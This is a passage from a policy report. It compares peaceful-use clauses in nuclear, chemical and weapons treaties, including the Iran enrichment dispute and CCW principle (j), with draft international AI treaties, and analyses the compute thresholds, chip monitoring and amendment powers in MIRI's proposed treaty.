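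The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept. Earlier versions had dealt at length with Iran's breaches and the attacks on its facilities. The last version replaced those passages with a single paragraph in square brackets, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The draft kept some general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities.

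*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces the disputed paragraph. It expresses serious concern about unresolved non-compliance with safeguards and calls for a prompt return to compliance. It names a country only in its last words, which state that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping those words. Iran refused to accept them and also objected that the condemnation of the attacks had been removed.

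The sentence would have changed less than the dispute over it suggests, because Article II already bars Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons and the paragraph did not mention enrichment. The word "never" did go further than the treaty, which lets a party end that duty by withdrawing. Iran was also concerned about equal treatment, since the text would have named only Iran and not the two countries that had bombed it.

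Viet chose not to put the draft to the conference, so neither government had to block it in public. The conference was the third in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022, which had never happened before in the treaty's history. The American delegate said that Iran had held the other parties "hostage". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, puts more of the blame on the United States, for demanding the sentence on Iran while keeping out any criticism of its own attacks. Both governments had refused the obvious compromise, a document that mentioned either both Iran's breaches and the attacks or neither.

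Elbahtimy, who was at the conference, thinks that disputes other than the one over Iran could also have blocked the draft, and that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared much whether the draft passed. The five nuclear-weapon states had removed most of its disarmament commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) concludes that review conferences cannot be the main place for judging active crises, because asking a consensus body to take sides almost guarantees deadlock. It notes that the 1985 conference, held only four years after the attack on Iraq's reactor, reached agreement at a time when Washington and Moscow both wanted the conference to succeed. The next conference is in 2031.

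### Zero, three per cent or no limit

Many people took António Guterres's remark in December 2026 about enrichment under the NPT as support for Iran, because it implied a right to at least some enrichment, but Iran rejected it. Its mission in Vienna denied that the NPT or "any other binding international instrument" limits enrichment to 3 per cent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. The next day Iran added that it was not for the secretary-general to recognise its right or set the level, according to *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color.

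The mission's statement is literally correct, but it leaves out the Security Council. If the revived resolutions are in force, they forbid all Iranian enrichment until the Council is satisfied. The 3 per cent limit Guterres mentioned was therefore more than the resolutions allow, but less than the NPT allows on Iran's reading. Iran had good reason to refuse even a favourable remark from an official with no power to interpret the treaty, because accepting his limit would have weakened its claim that nobody may set one.

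### Cover for a weapons option, or a right denied

Iran's critics say that it used Article IV as cover. It hid enrichment work for years before claiming a right to it, and it still has not explained the uranium traces. It built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which has very little civilian use. Whenever inspectors or other governments pressed for answers, Iran called the pressure an attack on its rights.

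Iran's defenders reply that other states used force and politics to deny Iran the right. Mousavian (2026), in *Aljazeera Panel Discussion*, observes that Brazil, Argentina, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands enrich without objection while Iran faces demands for zero enrichment. Mousavian is a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, but the comparison is accurate. Iran also kept to the 2015 deal for at least a year after the United States left it, despite renewed American sanctions. Grenada Chronicle reports that US intelligence agencies had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a bomb.

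Each account fits some years better than others. Iran's hidden work before 2003 justified closer inspection and a temporary suspension of enrichment, but not a permanent ban, which no other party to the NPT has to accept. Between 2015 and 2018 Iran enriched under unusually strict inspection, and the United States ended that arrangement for reasons other than an Iranian breach. Iran later built up its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and is responsible for it. Inspections at the enrichment plants were the best way to find out what Iran was doing, and the bombing then ended them.

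### What other judges might have changed

Governments have tried most of the available ways of settling such a dispute on Iran.

| Who decides | How | What happened with Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | No procedure | Iran called enrichment its right; the United States denied it; Israel and the United States attacked |
| Review conference | Consensus, so any party can object | No agreed text on Iran in 2026 |
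| IAEA board | Majority vote of 35 governments | Findings of non-compliance in 2005 and 2025 |
| Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Demands to suspend enrichment from 2006; disputed return of sanctions in 2025 |
| Court or arbitrators | Judges apply the law, if both sides have consented | No ruling on Article IV |

A successful review conference could have produced an agreed reading of Article IV. To be useful, that reading would have had to settle whether a state that has broken its safeguards agreement may enrich uranium, and on what conditions. Iran and the United States would both have had to accept the answer, and if they could agree on that, they would have had little need for the conference.

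The IAEA's board could have acted faster in 2025, but its authority would still have covered only Iran's safeguards agreement. It can decide whether Iran reported its uranium but has no mandate to interpret Article IV, since the IAEA is not a party to the NPT.

The Security Council had the most power to change the outcome. If in 2006 it had set a test for lifting the suspension, such as two years of full inspections with no unexplained material, Iran would have known what it had to do to resume enrichment. Iran might still have refused, but other governments would have learned more about its intentions from that refusal than they did from its rejection of an open-ended suspension.

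The NPT gives no court authority over disputes between its parties. Iran's safeguards agreement, like the standard model, provides for arbitration of disputes with the IAEA by a panel to which each side names at least one member. But the panel cannot review a finding by the IAEA's board that the agency is unable to verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material, or any action the board takes as a result. These are the kinds of decisions a state would most want to challenge. The CWC is only slightly better, because its parties can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree.

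If Iran had been able to take its case to such a court in 2005, it would probably, on the evidence, have lost on its failure to report. It might well have won a ruling that enrichment under safeguards is lawful for a state that is not making a bomb. After such a ruling, the Council could still have ordered a suspension under the Charter, but nobody could have treated enrichment as illegal in itself, and Iran could not have presented its failure to answer questions about missing material as a defence of its rights.

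A judgment would not have kept the United States in the 2015 deal or prevented the bombing, and it would have come slowly. In the case over American sanctions, the court took until February 2021 to decide that it could hear the complaint Iran had filed in 2018. An advisory opinion does not require the consent of the states in dispute. The UN General Assembly can request one by vote, as it did in the 1990s on the legality of nuclear weapons, but it has never requested one on Article IV.

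A drafter could have inspectors and the agency's board establish the facts, and a tribunal with compulsory jurisdiction and a deadline of a few months decide what the clause protects. The treaty would set out what a violator loses, for how long, and what it must do to recover its rights. No treaty can exempt itself from Article 103, but a clear test for restoring the right would give the Security Council a standard it could adopt, and would make it easier to see when the Council was demanding more than the treaty requires.

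### Leaving the treaty

A state that rejects every decision against it can still leave the NPT. Article X lets a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and explain its reasons, but it needs nobody's approval. Bombing safeguarded plants is a very clear example of such an event.

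Iranian politicians have threatened to withdraw from the NPT for years. In March 2026 a member of parliament introduced a bill, "Support for the Nuclear Rights of the Iranian Nation". It would take Iran out of the treaty and seek new agreements with partner countries on peaceful technology (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). The Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, could veto the bill. Withdrawal would also need the Supreme Leader's approval (Ghana News Agency, *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2025).

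The debate over leaving the NPT grew in November. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense argument in Iranian society and among those in power. Two days later a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said the bills were ready and members could pass them urgently once the country's leadership decided. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the treaty applied to Iran as long as it was a member. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported both statements.

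Threatening to leave the treaty may serve Iran better than leaving. Analysts interviewed in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) argue that Iran gains from staying in while limiting inspections, because this keeps others uncertain. Giving notice would look like a decision to build a bomb, and the three-month notice period would give Israel and the United States time to attack again. Giving notice could also endanger Russian cooperation at the Bushehr nuclear plant.

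If Iran withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards agreement would lapse, and it would lose its treaty claim to peaceful exchange because Article IV protects only parties. Withdrawal would not affect the Security Council's demands, which rest on the UN Charter. If the revived resolutions are valid, Iran would still be banned from enrichment and could no longer cite the peaceful-uses clause against the ban.

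A withdrawal could cost the other parties more than a member, because a state could use its years in the treaty to learn enrichment and build up material, then leave with both. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Flatoff calls that withdrawal illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice, and some UN documents still treat its status as uncertain, but the uncertainty has had no practical effect on its weapons.

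In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to take back equipment from a state that leaves the treaty. Such a right would have little effect on Iran, which makes its own centrifuges. Under a stronger rule, all material and plants from a state's years of membership would stay under inspection after it withdrew. This rule would have to be in the treaty from the start, because a government already thinking of leaving has no reason to agree to it.

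## What existing AI texts and draft treaties say about ordinary use

Governments have already agreed on one peaceful-uses clause for AI. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have spent more than ten years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without human intervention. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles for that work. Under principle (j), discussions and policy measures in the CCW should not hold back progress in, or access to, "peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies".

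The principle resembles the manner-of-implementation clauses in the older treaties, but it omits the words "designed to", which soften those clauses in the NPT and the BWC. Read literally, it therefore rules out any measure that slows civilian robotics, even if the effect is slight and unintended.

States could accept such a broad rule because it is not binding. The word "should" makes it advice, and the parties adopted the whole list without prejudice to later discussions. The rule also covers only what they do within the CCW, so it does not apply to chip export restrictions that a government imposes under its own law.

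### Who wanted principle (j)

The expert group that runs the talks wrote in 2017 that its work should not hamper civilian research, and principle (j) was on its list by the end of 2018. Russia was among the governments that pressed the point. In a working paper summarised by UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, Russia argued that a definition of autonomous weapons should not limit technological progress or harm research on peaceful robotics and AI. The definition in the same paper excludes unmanned aircraft and existing highly automated military systems. Concern for peaceful research therefore supported a definition that would also have exempted many weapons armies already had.

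The United States read the principle most broadly, in *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). It argued that governments should not restrict research on autonomy merely because the results could be used in weapons. It gave driverless cars, medical diagnosis and surgery as examples of benefits, and added that "defensive or other beneficial" uses should also remain unhindered. That goes beyond the principle's text, which covers only peaceful uses. A missile-defence system may be lawful and useful, but, like a submarine reactor, it is not a peaceful use.

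Critics doubted that the clause was needed. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) questions whether the fear of hampering progress was sincere or just another way to slow the talks. (Article 36 is a British non-profit named after a 1977 treaty provision on reviewing new weapons.) Richard Moyes, who wrote the commentary, finds it implausible that states would accidentally ban sensors, computers and algorithms in general. He adds that technology companies had expressed no such concern, and that the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons had no effect on civilian lasers.

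The laser example is persuasive for a treaty of the same kind. The laser ban covers weapons designed to blind people, and enforcing it does not require inspecting eye clinics. The example is much less persuasive for a frontier-risk body, which would regulate the chips and training runs that ordinary AI also depends on.

Moyes takes the word "access" more seriously. If a weapons treaty led governments to label some technology dual-use, exporters might make political decisions about who could buy it. That would depend on the treaty's drafting, which Moyes thinks the principle could usefully guide. But the principle's key term, "intelligent autonomous technologies", is undefined, and the list doesn't explain how it relates to the weapons technologies that the other principles cover.

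Developing countries led the campaigns over Article IV of the NPT, but not the one for peaceful-use protection in the talks on autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Working paper* (2022) asks for a binding treaty on these weapons and lists the "technology gap amongst States" as a subject for discussion, but does not ask for protection of peaceful use. The most likely explanation is that the talks did not threaten the supply of anything the Movement's members wanted to buy.

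The same year, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated principle (j) in the preamble of their own proposal, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The rest of the proposal has no rule on peaceful use, but it does allow for "commercial restrictions on proprietary information" when states share their experience of testing and reviewing weapons. The sponsors had narrowed the general promise to a more practical protection for trade secrets.

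### How the clause dropped out of the drafts

By December 2025 the expert group had a nearly complete draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It contains no peaceful-uses clause, but its definition of an autonomous weapon protects civilian technology. The system must combine "one or more weapons" with components that can identify, select and engage a target. Software that recognises weeds for a farm robot falls outside this definition, even if an army could adapt it.

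This resembles the CWC's method of banning one thing and leaving the rest alone, except that the CWC's ban depends on the owner's purpose and the weapons draft's definition depends on what the system can do. At the group's last session, in September 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said for the record that the definition did not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria but had not adopted them. A capability test is easier to apply, and here it places little burden on civilian users because a system without a weapon is excluded whatever it can do. A general-purpose AI model would have no comparable feature to separate civilian systems from weapons.

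In September the chair also removed from the draft the paragraph most likely to affect industry. The December version had asked states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia regretted that the text did not deal with transfers or the risk of diversion.

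The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When in den Bosch later presented it, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a definition, the laws of war, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention civilian technology.

Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, stated that nothing in the report affected states' ability to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities", which is a savings clause. It also said it understood the report not to require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Nigeria and Italy had wanted suppliers to share equipment and knowledge in 1968, whereas Turkey wanted to make sure that nobody could ask for such sharing. The chair agreed to record Turkey's statement, but it does not commit other governments.

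Supporters of a treaty hoped that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 would order negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority had to keep making concessions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

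The expert group therefore has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, Jurist reports. The wording they disputed that night did not concern peaceful use. If the instrument covers only how armed forces use their weapons, it will have little need for a peaceful-use clause. But if Armenia gets rules on transfers, exporters may need licences for cameras, navigation software and other parts with civilian uses, and buyers would have good reason to want principle (j) in a binding text.

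### Claims to access

Outside the weapons talks, governments discussing ordinary use mainly argue about who should have access to AI. China made the broadest claim in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The wording resembles the NPT's inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy, but has no condition about weapons.

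The initiative also opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers in the AI supply chain. This is a limit on controls, and its obvious target is the American restrictions on chips. But the initiative is a statement of Chinese policy that no exporter has accepted as an obligation, and states can easily disagree about which measures are "coercive".

China's later proposals put more emphasis on helping other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to spread AI's benefits and coordinate its governance. Such an organisation could train engineers and share models, but it could not make the United States license chip exports. A country that relied on it for models would also depend on China, rather than the United States, being willing to supply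 them.

The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in July 2024. The resolution applies only to non-military AI. It encourages states to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure and technology, and favours a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which China can cite against export controls. The United States could still join the consensus because the resolution is not binding and does not mention licensing, and because an exporter can always say that it bases its controls on risk rather than on country.

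The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused more on practical help. Its main text on access, the voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, aims to give more countries the basic resources to build and use AI. At the summit, António Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion for AI skills, data and computing power in developing countries. Contributions would be voluntary, like those to the fund that the BWC's parties have been discussing.

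In August 2025 the General Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every UN member can discuss the subject. Its agenda includes the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries, as well as open-source software and models. Developing states have used UN debates on AI to ask for computing power, training and a larger say in the rules. A government could receive all of these and still have no protection against inspections or refused licences. Mia Mottley's demand in Barbados that every country be able to build AI on its own terms comes closer to asking for such protection.

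The weapons talks and the debates on access have hardly overlapped. The preamble to the 2025 United Nations draft resolution on autonomous weapons recognises that new technologies "hold great promise for the advancement of human welfare", but this wording gives nobody a claim to them.

### Export controls and their exemptions

The rules that already restrict ordinary AI use are national. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, arguing that they could help China develop weapons and military systems. Two years earlier, in its commentary on principle (j), the United States had argued against restricting research for that kind of reason. The two positions are formally compatible because the principle covers only measures taken within the CCW, but this distinction would make little difference to a Chinese hospital that cannot buy chips for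 medical research.

American officials judge a chip mainly by its performance, which they can measure, while the buyer's purpose is hard to check. This method inevitably restricts some harmless products. When the Commerce Department tightened its export rules in 2023, the new rules covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers. Nvidia then designed a slightly slower version for China.

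In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an "AI diffusion" rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries but exempted small orders. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would have needed no licence and would not have counted towards the cap. The White House expected this exemption to cover most orders, especially from universities and hospitals. The rule would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements applied.

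The exemption for small orders is the closest export law has come to a working peaceful-uses clause for AI. A university could have known from the size of its order whether it needed permission, without proving good intentions. But the exemption rested only on one government's choice, and the next government removed it along with the caps.

The security argument for chip controls has also become harder to separate from commerce. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Officials could argue that the H200 was no longer the best chip available, but the payment does not make it less useful to an army. A buyer later refused a licence could reasonably ask whether the refusal was based on security or money.

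In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. It would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website or an app.

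Most ordinary users would therefore notice no change. A clinic in Kenya could keep using a Chinese chatbot, and a programmer could keep using a model that anyone can already download. But a bank might need Beijing's permission to run a restricted model on its own computers to keep customers' data private. The draft also makes China's position at the UN more awkward, because China opposes barriers in the AI supply chain while preparing some of its own. China can reply that the list is narrow and partly meant to prevent misuse, which is what members of the Australia Group say about their own lists.

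American export law likewise does not restrict most published technology. Both governments have practical reasons for this, because neither can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and their own developers benefit from open research. But publishing a chip's design does not give a buyer the chip, so an exemption for public knowledge is most useful to countries that already have the computers to use it.

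### What the draft treaties protect

Proposals for an AI treaty often include benefit sharing, which gives other countries access to AI, or part of what it produces, in return for accepting the rules. The comparison below separates this promise of access from limits on controls.

| Text | Status | What it offers other countries | What it does about controls on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle (j), 2019 | Agreed, not binding | Nothing | Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful use |
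| China's initiative, 2023 | One government's policy | Support for developing countries | Opposes unilateral barriers |
| UN capacity-building resolution, 2024 | Agreed, not binding | Skills, infrastructure and technology | Favours a non-discriminatory business environment |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on its parties | Cooperation and exchange of information | Leaves out most research before release |
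| Miotti's draft, 2023 | Private proposal | Shared benefits (Article VII) | Protects stricter national rules (Article XI) |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Private proposal | Incentives to join | Applies its main duties above a compute threshold |

Andrea Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 would set a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Under Article VII, the parties would promise to share AI's benefits on terms to be negotiated among themselves. Governments that signed to get those benefits would be relying on a promise like the one in Article X of the BWC, which has produced little.

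Article XI of Miotti's draft is a savings clause that preserves the right of states to regulate AI more strictly than the treaty does, which is the reverse of a peaceful-uses clause. The treaty's cap does not apply to smaller models, but Article XI confirms that any government may restrict them.

Such an article is useful because it assures countries that the treaty lets them set a lower cap at home. The drafters of older treaties also wanted to leave room for stricter rules. The NPT preserves the right of states to set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, likewise lets its parties give people more protection than it requires.

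That convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory can rely on this exclusion more easily than on a general right to peaceful use, because it specifies an activity and a point in time. But the exclusion would suit a frontier-risk body badly, because such a body would be concerned with what a powerful model might do before its release, a period the convention mostly leaves out.

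The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would require developers of models above a compute threshold to accept audits of the models, their security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Developers of smaller models would not have these duties, so for most developers the threshold would serve the same purpose as a peaceful-uses clause.

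The protection would last only until the threshold was lowered. The proposal is flexible so that the rules can follow new research, which is sensible because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. But whoever can lower the threshold can bring ordinary developers under the audits without amending the treaty. The IAEA, by contrast, needed each state's consent before it could inspect more places. A treaty with a movable threshold needs a similarly strong rule about who may move it, how far and on what evidence.

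Protecting ordinary use is harder for proposals that work through hardware, such as the Secure Chips Agreement of 2025, because the same chips serve dangerous and ordinary uses. A security feature built into every advanced chip would affect everyone who uses one. Those users would need limits on what the feature may report and on when anyone may use it to switch a chip off, which a compute threshold for training would not provide.

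The claim that AI proposals offer benefits but contain little about limits is therefore mostly right. It holds for the UN texts, the New Delhi summit, Miotti's draft and "Chips for Peace", which would share benefits among its members while restricting supplies to everyone else. It is wrong for principle (j), which is purely a limit, and it overlooks the exclusions and thresholds that keep some activities outside a treaty. The GGE on LAWS draft shows that a good definition can make a separate clause unnecessary when the dangerous object is easy to distinguish from the harmless one.

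The two are much harder to tell apart with general-purpose AI. A government can also restrict ordinary use through its own export law, even if the treaty's agency does not restrict it. Article XI of Miotti's draft would leave that power intact. A narrower version could let each party set stricter rules for developers on its own territory, but bar it from using those rules as grounds to refuse ordinary chips or software to another party that complies with the treaty.

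## Drafting a clause for a frontier AI body and testing it

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published a draft AI treaty. It is one of the few proposals that describe the new body's powers in enough detail to show what a clause protecting ordinary use would have to limit. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Most governments would find the draft far too strict, which makes it a good test, because a clause that could limit this body could probably limit a milder one.

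A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website If Anyone Builds It and accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The two versions set the same main limits but differ greatly on who may change those limits.

### What the draft restricts

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. An international agency monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24. In the web version, a developer must report such a run before it starts, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval".

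The draft also limits hardware. Anyone whose chips together exceed the capacity of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The agency would use inspectors, cameras and power readings to check whether anyone was using the chips for banned training. It could also slow the connections between chips, which hampers training much more than it hampers running a finished model. If the agency could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

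The hardware limit and the training limits fit together. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, and in practice a training run might use half of that. For 16 chips, this gives:

16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed, an unmonitored cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. MIRI estimates half those times because it assumes lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast.

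Ordinary projects are much smaller. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, for a model with 70 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have passed 10^26 FLOP.

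| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 16 H100s at half use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^20 | Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens | 15 hours |
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | 15 days |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models | 5 months |
| 10^24 | Ban on new training runs | 4 years |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from 2024 | 12 years |
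| 10^26 | The largest training runs | 400 years |

A hospital could therefore adapt a large open model to its own records without asking permission. But many small users rent chips from cloud companies, so even their smallest jobs would run in a monitored facility.

### Who may move the limits

| | November 2025 version | Web version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones |
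| Usual decision rule | Consensus | Majority, with no vetoes |
| Changing the thresholds | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes the change | The Director-General at once for 30 days, then the council by majority |
| Amending the treaty | Consensus of the council | Acceptance by every party |
| Research on applications, such as medicine | "Permitted and encouraged" | No specific protection |

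The web version protects the treaty's general purposes better than its specific limits. One party can block an amendment, but the Director-General can immediately reduce the training thresholds, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the scope of permitted research if "inaction poses a security risk". To keep the change beyond 30 days, the council needs only a majority of the members present and voting. With a quorum of ten, six governments could end every other country's freedom to train small models.

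Exemptions are harder to adopt than restrictions. The draft lets the council create "carve-outs" for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, but only by a two-thirds vote and in forms the Director-General considers safe.

In the November version, the United States and China can each veto a cut in the thresholds, and no other country can. If the two agree, they can also amend the treaty for everyone. A developer in Brazil would therefore have to rely on one of them to object to changes that would harm it.

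Neither version has an article that protects ordinary use of AI from the rest of the treaty. Both preambles mention preserving access to AI's benefits, but this gives nobody a right. The November version's sentence on application research would be more useful if the technical body could not redefine the categories of restricted research.

Both of MIRI's versions let parties use force as a last resort against a superintelligence project, but forbid them to use that power as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a government or extracting resources. No similar rule against pretexts covers the everyday power to inspect data centres and approve training runs. A party with a complaint about that everyday power takes it to the council that supervises the agency. Withdrawing does not help much either, because the state must then remove or disable its large chip clusters.

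### Why "peaceful" is the wrong test for AI

The older treaties could protect peaceful use because nobody makes a nuclear or chemical weapon without deciding to. A power company's uranium stays in its fuel rods unless someone diverts it. With AI, a developer might create something dangerous without meaning to. If a company trained an enormous model to discover medicines, that entirely civilian training run could itself produce a system the company cannot control.

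Many people doubt this could happen, but the word "peaceful" works badly even for those who worry only about misuse. A general model that helps a chemist design drugs may also help a criminal design poisons, and the developer's intentions don't affect what someone does with a copy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit the stated purpose would not help either. Nobody can say how much computing power is too much for finding a cancer drug, because a larger, more capable model might well be better at it.

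Ideally, the limit would depend on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. After training, the model already exists, and Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Compute is a rough substitute for capability, but a developer knows in advance how much it will use, and an inspector can check the amount.

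MIRI's draft goes further and infers purpose from the amount. It treats unauthorised development above the limits as aimed at creating superintelligence, whatever the developer says. This avoids the kind of argument over intent that governments have had about Iran's enrichment for more than twenty years, but it means treating some harmless projects as dangerous.

Purpose is still a good test for the agency's own conduct, because applying it doesn't require forecasting a model's abilities. For example, an inspector who copies a company's customer list is not preventing a catastrophe.

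### How quickly the limits go out of date

A compute threshold corresponds to a given level of capability only for a while, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10^24 FLOP at the start will take this much after t years:

C(t) = 10^24 / r^t

MIRI's draft assumes that r is 3. After five years, the same capability would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the amount that the draft leaves free from oversight. To keep banning that capability, the agency would have to ban runs that developers originally did not have to report.

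The newest overall estimate is much higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after five years | Time until the need falls from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3 × 10^22 | 6.6 years |
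| 3 times (MIRI's draft) | 4 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^19 | 2 years |
| 50 times (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 3 × 10^15 | 14 months |

The last row shows that these rates are a poor guide to the distant future. A single H100 performs 3 × 10^15 operations in a few seconds, and nobody expects to train a powerful model that fast. The estimates also rest on few data points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on a subjective weighting of trends at different capability levels. Ho warns that relaxing some common statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold.

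A treaty that capped training might slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from scaling up a few innovations that work better in larger runs. In one of its comparisons, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers who could not train larger models would miss further gains of this kind.

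But Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and a cap would not stop that. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Large models already trained would stay in use under MIRI's draft, so small developers could keep training on their outputs, and a drafter should not count on a cap to solve the problem.

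MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP based on the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, a developer could reach the same capability within the unmonitored limit by mid-2027. But the 10^24 threshold is deliberately cautious. If the danger begins with models that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025, governments have about two more years.

### An illustrative clause

The text below is this report's own illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. "The Agency" is the frontier-risk body. The treaty would have to define "catastrophic harm" elsewhere.

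> 1. The Agency shall not (a) prohibit or require approval for a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP; (b) prohibit or require approval for running a model whose training complied with this Agreement or ended before its entry into force; or (c) inspect or monitor a set of chips with a combined capacity of 16 H100s or less. In a declared facility, the Agency may check whether an activity falls within (a) or (b). An operator who obstructs the check loses this protection. Successive training runs by one developer on the same model count as one run.
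>
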